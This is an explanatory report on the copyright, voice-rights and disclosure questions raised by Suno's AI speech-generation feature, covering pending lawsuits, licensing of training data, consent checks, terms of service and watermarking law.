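On 30 October Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until it rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno wants that ruling by summary judgment, without a trial. By early December 2026, no decision on fair use or on the pause seems to have become public. Even a clear win for Suno in the first case might not end the second, because the first concerns its past models and the second also covers v6.

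### Other claims against Suno

Suno faces several other claims. The table's November entries come from Chen (2026), *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*, and Loupia (2026), *Suno fait l'objet de deux nouvelles plaintes*. The rest come from Music Business Worldwide.

| Date | Claimant | Claim or result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Koda, a Danish rights society | Sued in Copenhagen |
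| 31 July 2026 | GEMA, a German rights society | Won a copyright case in Munich |
| 17 August 2026 | Round Hill Music, a publisher | Sued Suno and the data company Bright Data, with damages it puts at about $1 billion or more |
| 1 September 2026 | Jason Isbell and three other artists | Proposed a class action over the commercial use of their names and likenesses |
| 2 September 2026 | SOCAN, a Canadian rights society | Filed a claim in the Federal Court of Canada |
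| November 2026 | Elvis Presley's rights holders | Sued over songs that allegedly imitate his voice |
| November 2026 | Eminem's publisher | Sued over allegedly copied lyrics |

*Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that Suno disagrees with the Munich ruling and is considering options including an appeal. The Isbell and Presley cases are the most relevant to Speech because they concern people's identities as well as their recordings.

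### What trained Speech

Suno hasn't disclosed which recordings it used to train Speech. Brody didn't mention training data or licences in his launch post, and he didn't say whether Speech is built on v6.

His description of v6's training data therefore may not apply to Speech. If Suno adapted v6 to speak, the licensed music would presumably be part of Speech too. If it trained a separate model, the music might come from the same partners or from somewhere else. The most awkward case would be if Suno built Speech from one of its retired song models, because the Warner settlement required Suno to withdraw them. There is no public evidence that Speech was built from one.

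The v6 licences may not cover Speech. Suno hasn't published them, so outsiders can't tell whether Warner, BMG and Believe agreed to let their music be used to train a model that adds piano to a bedtime story. A licence for "audio" would probably allow it, but one limited to songs might not.

The voices are a bigger gap, because record companies mostly own recordings of singing, and a model needs many hours of spoken recordings to learn how people read a story or pause in a speech. Suno could have hired actors, licensed audiobooks, used old recordings that are out of copyright, or taken speech from the internet, as it did with music. It has not confirmed any of these, and each would have different consequences for the people whose voices it used.

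The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training material. It is unclear whether an audio model like Speech counts as general-purpose. If it does, the summary could answer some of these questions, though it wouldn't have to name every recording.

### A living poet's words

Suppose a user pastes in a poem by a living poet and asks Speech to read it in the style of a famous actor, over quiet strings. The user then posts the track on a video channel that earns ad revenue. The words, the voice and the finished track each raise a separate legal question.

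A poet, or a publisher who has acquired the rights, controls the copying, adaptation and public performance of a poem. In the United States and the EU, that control generally lasts until 70 years after the poet's death. Recording a reading of the poem copies it, even if the user credits the poet and changes nothing.

US law gives musicians a licence to record their own version of a released song without asking the songwriter, as long as they pay a set fee. The licence covers only musical works, so the user in this example needs the poet's permission. A fair use argument would be weak because the track uses the whole poem and earns money. Someone who plays the reading once at home is far less likely to face a complaint.

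Suno puts this risk on the user. Under its May 2026 terms, users promised that their submissions wouldn't violate anyone's rights, according to a clause stored by ConductAtlas. A longer extract on ConductAtlas shows that they also promised Suno could use the text, including to train its models, without further permission or payment. Someone who has copied a poem from a book can't honestly make either promise.

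Suno's filters may not catch copyrighted text in spoken tracks. Shulman (2026) wrote in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that Suno works with Audible Magic, Musixmatch and other companies to screen uploaded audio and lyrics. Musixmatch is best known for its catalogue of song lyrics, which may not include a poem that nobody has set to music. Suno hasn't announced a similar check for poems, speeches or stories.

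### A famous actor's voice

Anyone may read slowly, growl or leave long pauses, or ask a model to do so, because nobody owns a manner of speaking. The legal risk starts when listeners would recognise a particular person.

US copyright law gives the actor little help, because copyright in a recording covers the recorded sounds but doesn't prevent someone else from imitating them. The actor would have to rely on rights in their own identity, which come mostly from state law.

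California's best-known voice case began when Bette Midler declined to sing in a Ford commercial and the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that Midler could sue, because the advertisers had deliberately imitated a famous and distinctive voice to sell a product. Since 2025 California has also protected dead performers against digital replicas of their voices in sound recordings.

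Tennessee went further in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice against simulation as well as direct copying. The act can also apply to companies whose tools are primarily meant to produce people's voices without permission. Generating speech has other purposes, so under this law the user who publishes the imitation of the actor is probably more exposed than Suno. In April 2025 members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, which would create a national right over digital replicas.

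The EU has no single law on voice replicas, so protection depends largely on each country's rules. A German case closely resembles the poem example. Manfred Lehmann, the actor who dubs Bruce Willis into German, sued a YouTuber who had published two videos using an AI voice that resembled his. In August 2025 a Berlin court ruled that this violated Lehmann's rights and ordered the YouTuber to pay him €4,000, its estimate of what a licence would have cost, plus legal expenses.

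If a user types an actor's name, Suno may remove it or refuse the request. Shulman wrote that when a prompt names an artist, Suno replaces the name with a description of the musical style. Suno also warns on its moderation help page that songs containing the names of well-known "artists or people" may not generate. Both rules predate Speech, and Suno hasn't explained how they apply to requests for an actor's speaking voice.

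Deleting the name also doesn't prevent a resemblance. The user could describe the actor's age, accent, pitch and pace, and try again until the result sounded right. Presley's rights holders make a similar complaint about songs. Suno refuses prompts that include an artist's name, but they allege that it still produces Presley's voice. No court has ruled on the claim. Comparing the finished audio with recordings of famous people would address the problem more directly, but the check would have to allow for ordinary people who happen to sound like them.

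### Suno's rules and the consent step in Voices

Suno's *Community Guidelines* (2026) prohibit using a real person's voice or likeness without permission. They also ban impersonation and "deceptive audio presented as real". Penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban, and users can appeal.

The ban on deceptive audio matters more for speech than for songs. Few people would mistake a country song about a politician for a confession, but some might believe a spoken track, especially if someone removed the music. Suno relies on automated systems, moderators and user reports to find violations, but a track sent privately to one person may never be reported.

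Voices, Suno's tool for singing in one's own voice, has a stricter process. Users provide a recording, tick a box to confirm that they have the rights to the voice, and read a phrase aloud. Suno compares the phrase with the recording to check that both come from the same person, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno brings its voice clone tool to iOS and Android*. Suno's terms let users make voice models only of themselves, so a friend would not be allowed to model an actor's voice even with the actor's written permission. ConductAtlas found that restriction still in the September 2026 version of the terms.

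The spoken phrase makes it harder to upload an actor's film dialogue and use it as one's own voice. It might not stop a good live imitation, whether by a person or by software. Suno hasn't published how often the check makes mistakes.

It isn't known whether Voices works with Speech. In a May 2026 copy of the *Voices FAQ*, Suno told users to select the v5.5 model, but the copy predates v6 and Speech. If Speech only offers invented voices, the user can't upload the actor's recordings, though a description could still produce a similar voice.

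Combining the two features would help a bride's sister who wanted to record her speech in her own voice, but also create a new risk. Only the account holder can generate with a voice in Voices, but if the owner allows remixes, other people can remix a published song that contains it. A stranger could then make that voice sing new words. If the same permission applied to speech, a stranger could make the sister appear to say something she never said. Suno would need to separate permission to change the music from permission to change the words.

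### Who owns the finished track

Suno's current terms took effect on 3 September 2026, four weeks before Speech came out. They refer to "Output", a broad word that probably includes spoken tracks, but Suno hasn't confirmed this.

Under the *Suno Terms of Service*, as stored by ConductAtlas, Pro and Premier subscribers receive Suno's rights in "any Output owned by Suno" that they generate from their own material. Suno can only transfer rights it has, so it can't give a user a poet's rights in a poem or an actor's rights in their voice. Paying for Premier wouldn't make it legal to publish a track that uses either without permission.

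There may also be little copyright to transfer. The US Copyright Office requires human authorship, and Terms.Law advises that a song made entirely from a short prompt probably has no copyright. A spoken track can be different because the words are often the most important part. Someone who has Speech read their own poem still owns the poem, so another person could perhaps reuse the synthetic voice and the strings, but not the words.

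Users who keep their rights still give Suno a broad licence. Terms.Law explains that Suno may use their content to run, promote and improve its services, including its AI models, without further payment. The licence also covers a user's voice if the content includes it. A poet who pastes in an unpublished poem may therefore lose some control over where it goes.

Commercial use depends on the plan and on the download:

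- **Free users** may only use their tracks for personal, non-commercial purposes. Mubert's *Suno Download Limits* (2026), a guide from a competitor, explains that the seven lifetime downloads are for accounts opened before 3 September. Newer accounts get only occasional trial downloads, so someone who joined to try Speech may have none.
- **Pro and Premier subscribers** may sell eligible tracks, but only if they download them through Suno within their allowance. Unused downloads don't carry over to the next month.
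- **Platinum subscribers** pay for a plan that Suno advertises as including commercial use, but Terms.Law notes that the clause transferring Suno's rights names only Pro and Premier.
- **Remixes** made with Suno's remix tools are for non-commercial use on every plan.

Suno's terms, as quoted by Music Business Worldwide, prohibit users from getting around the limits by "recording or stream ripping" tracks. Suno has itself admitted using a downloading program to take training audio from YouTube.

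Shulman presented the limits in August as part of a set of principles. He wrote that AI should encourage originality rather than imitation, and that most music made on Suno has personal value even if nobody releases it. The limits on mass export fit this view. But if spoken tracks count as songs, a podcaster who downloaded a new spoken introduction every day would use up the Pro plan's 20 monthly downloads before the end of the month.

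If the poet or the actor sues, the user shouldn't expect Suno to pay. Terms.Law found no promise to cover subscribers' legal costs. Suno also limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months. For a Premier subscriber paying $30 a month, the limit is $180.

### Labels and watermarks

Shulman promised in August that Suno would adopt audio watermarks and fingerprints "in the coming weeks". A watermark is a signal hidden in the sound, while a fingerprint is a compact description of a recording that lets a platform recognise it again. He said both would resist tampering without affecting what people hear. Suno's terms forbid users from removing them to hide where a track came from.

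His post was about songs, and Suno hasn't said whether Speech tracks carry the same watermark. Speech could also be harder to mark if users cut it into short clips, because a five-second sentence has much less room for a hidden signal than a three-minute song.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio in a form that machines can detect. This rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Speech therefore had to comply by that date, whether regulators consider it a new system or part of an older one.

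The Act separately requires people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake to tell the audience that it is artificial. Deepfakes include audio that resembles a real person and could pass as authentic. If the work is obviously artistic or satirical, the maker can disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil it. The user with the monetised poetry channel might have to disclose a convincing imitation of the actor, but a parent making a private bedtime story would not.

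California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the audio they generate and offer a free tool to detect it. Suno has two million paying subscribers, so it appears to be large enough.

Shulman wrote that artists and platforms should decide what they want to disclose. That works for a visible label on most songs, but the European and Californian rules don't leave the hidden mark up to the artist. A label also wouldn't protect the user in the example. "Read by AI" tells listeners that the actor didn't record the poem, but doesn't give the user permission to use the actor's voice or the poet's words.
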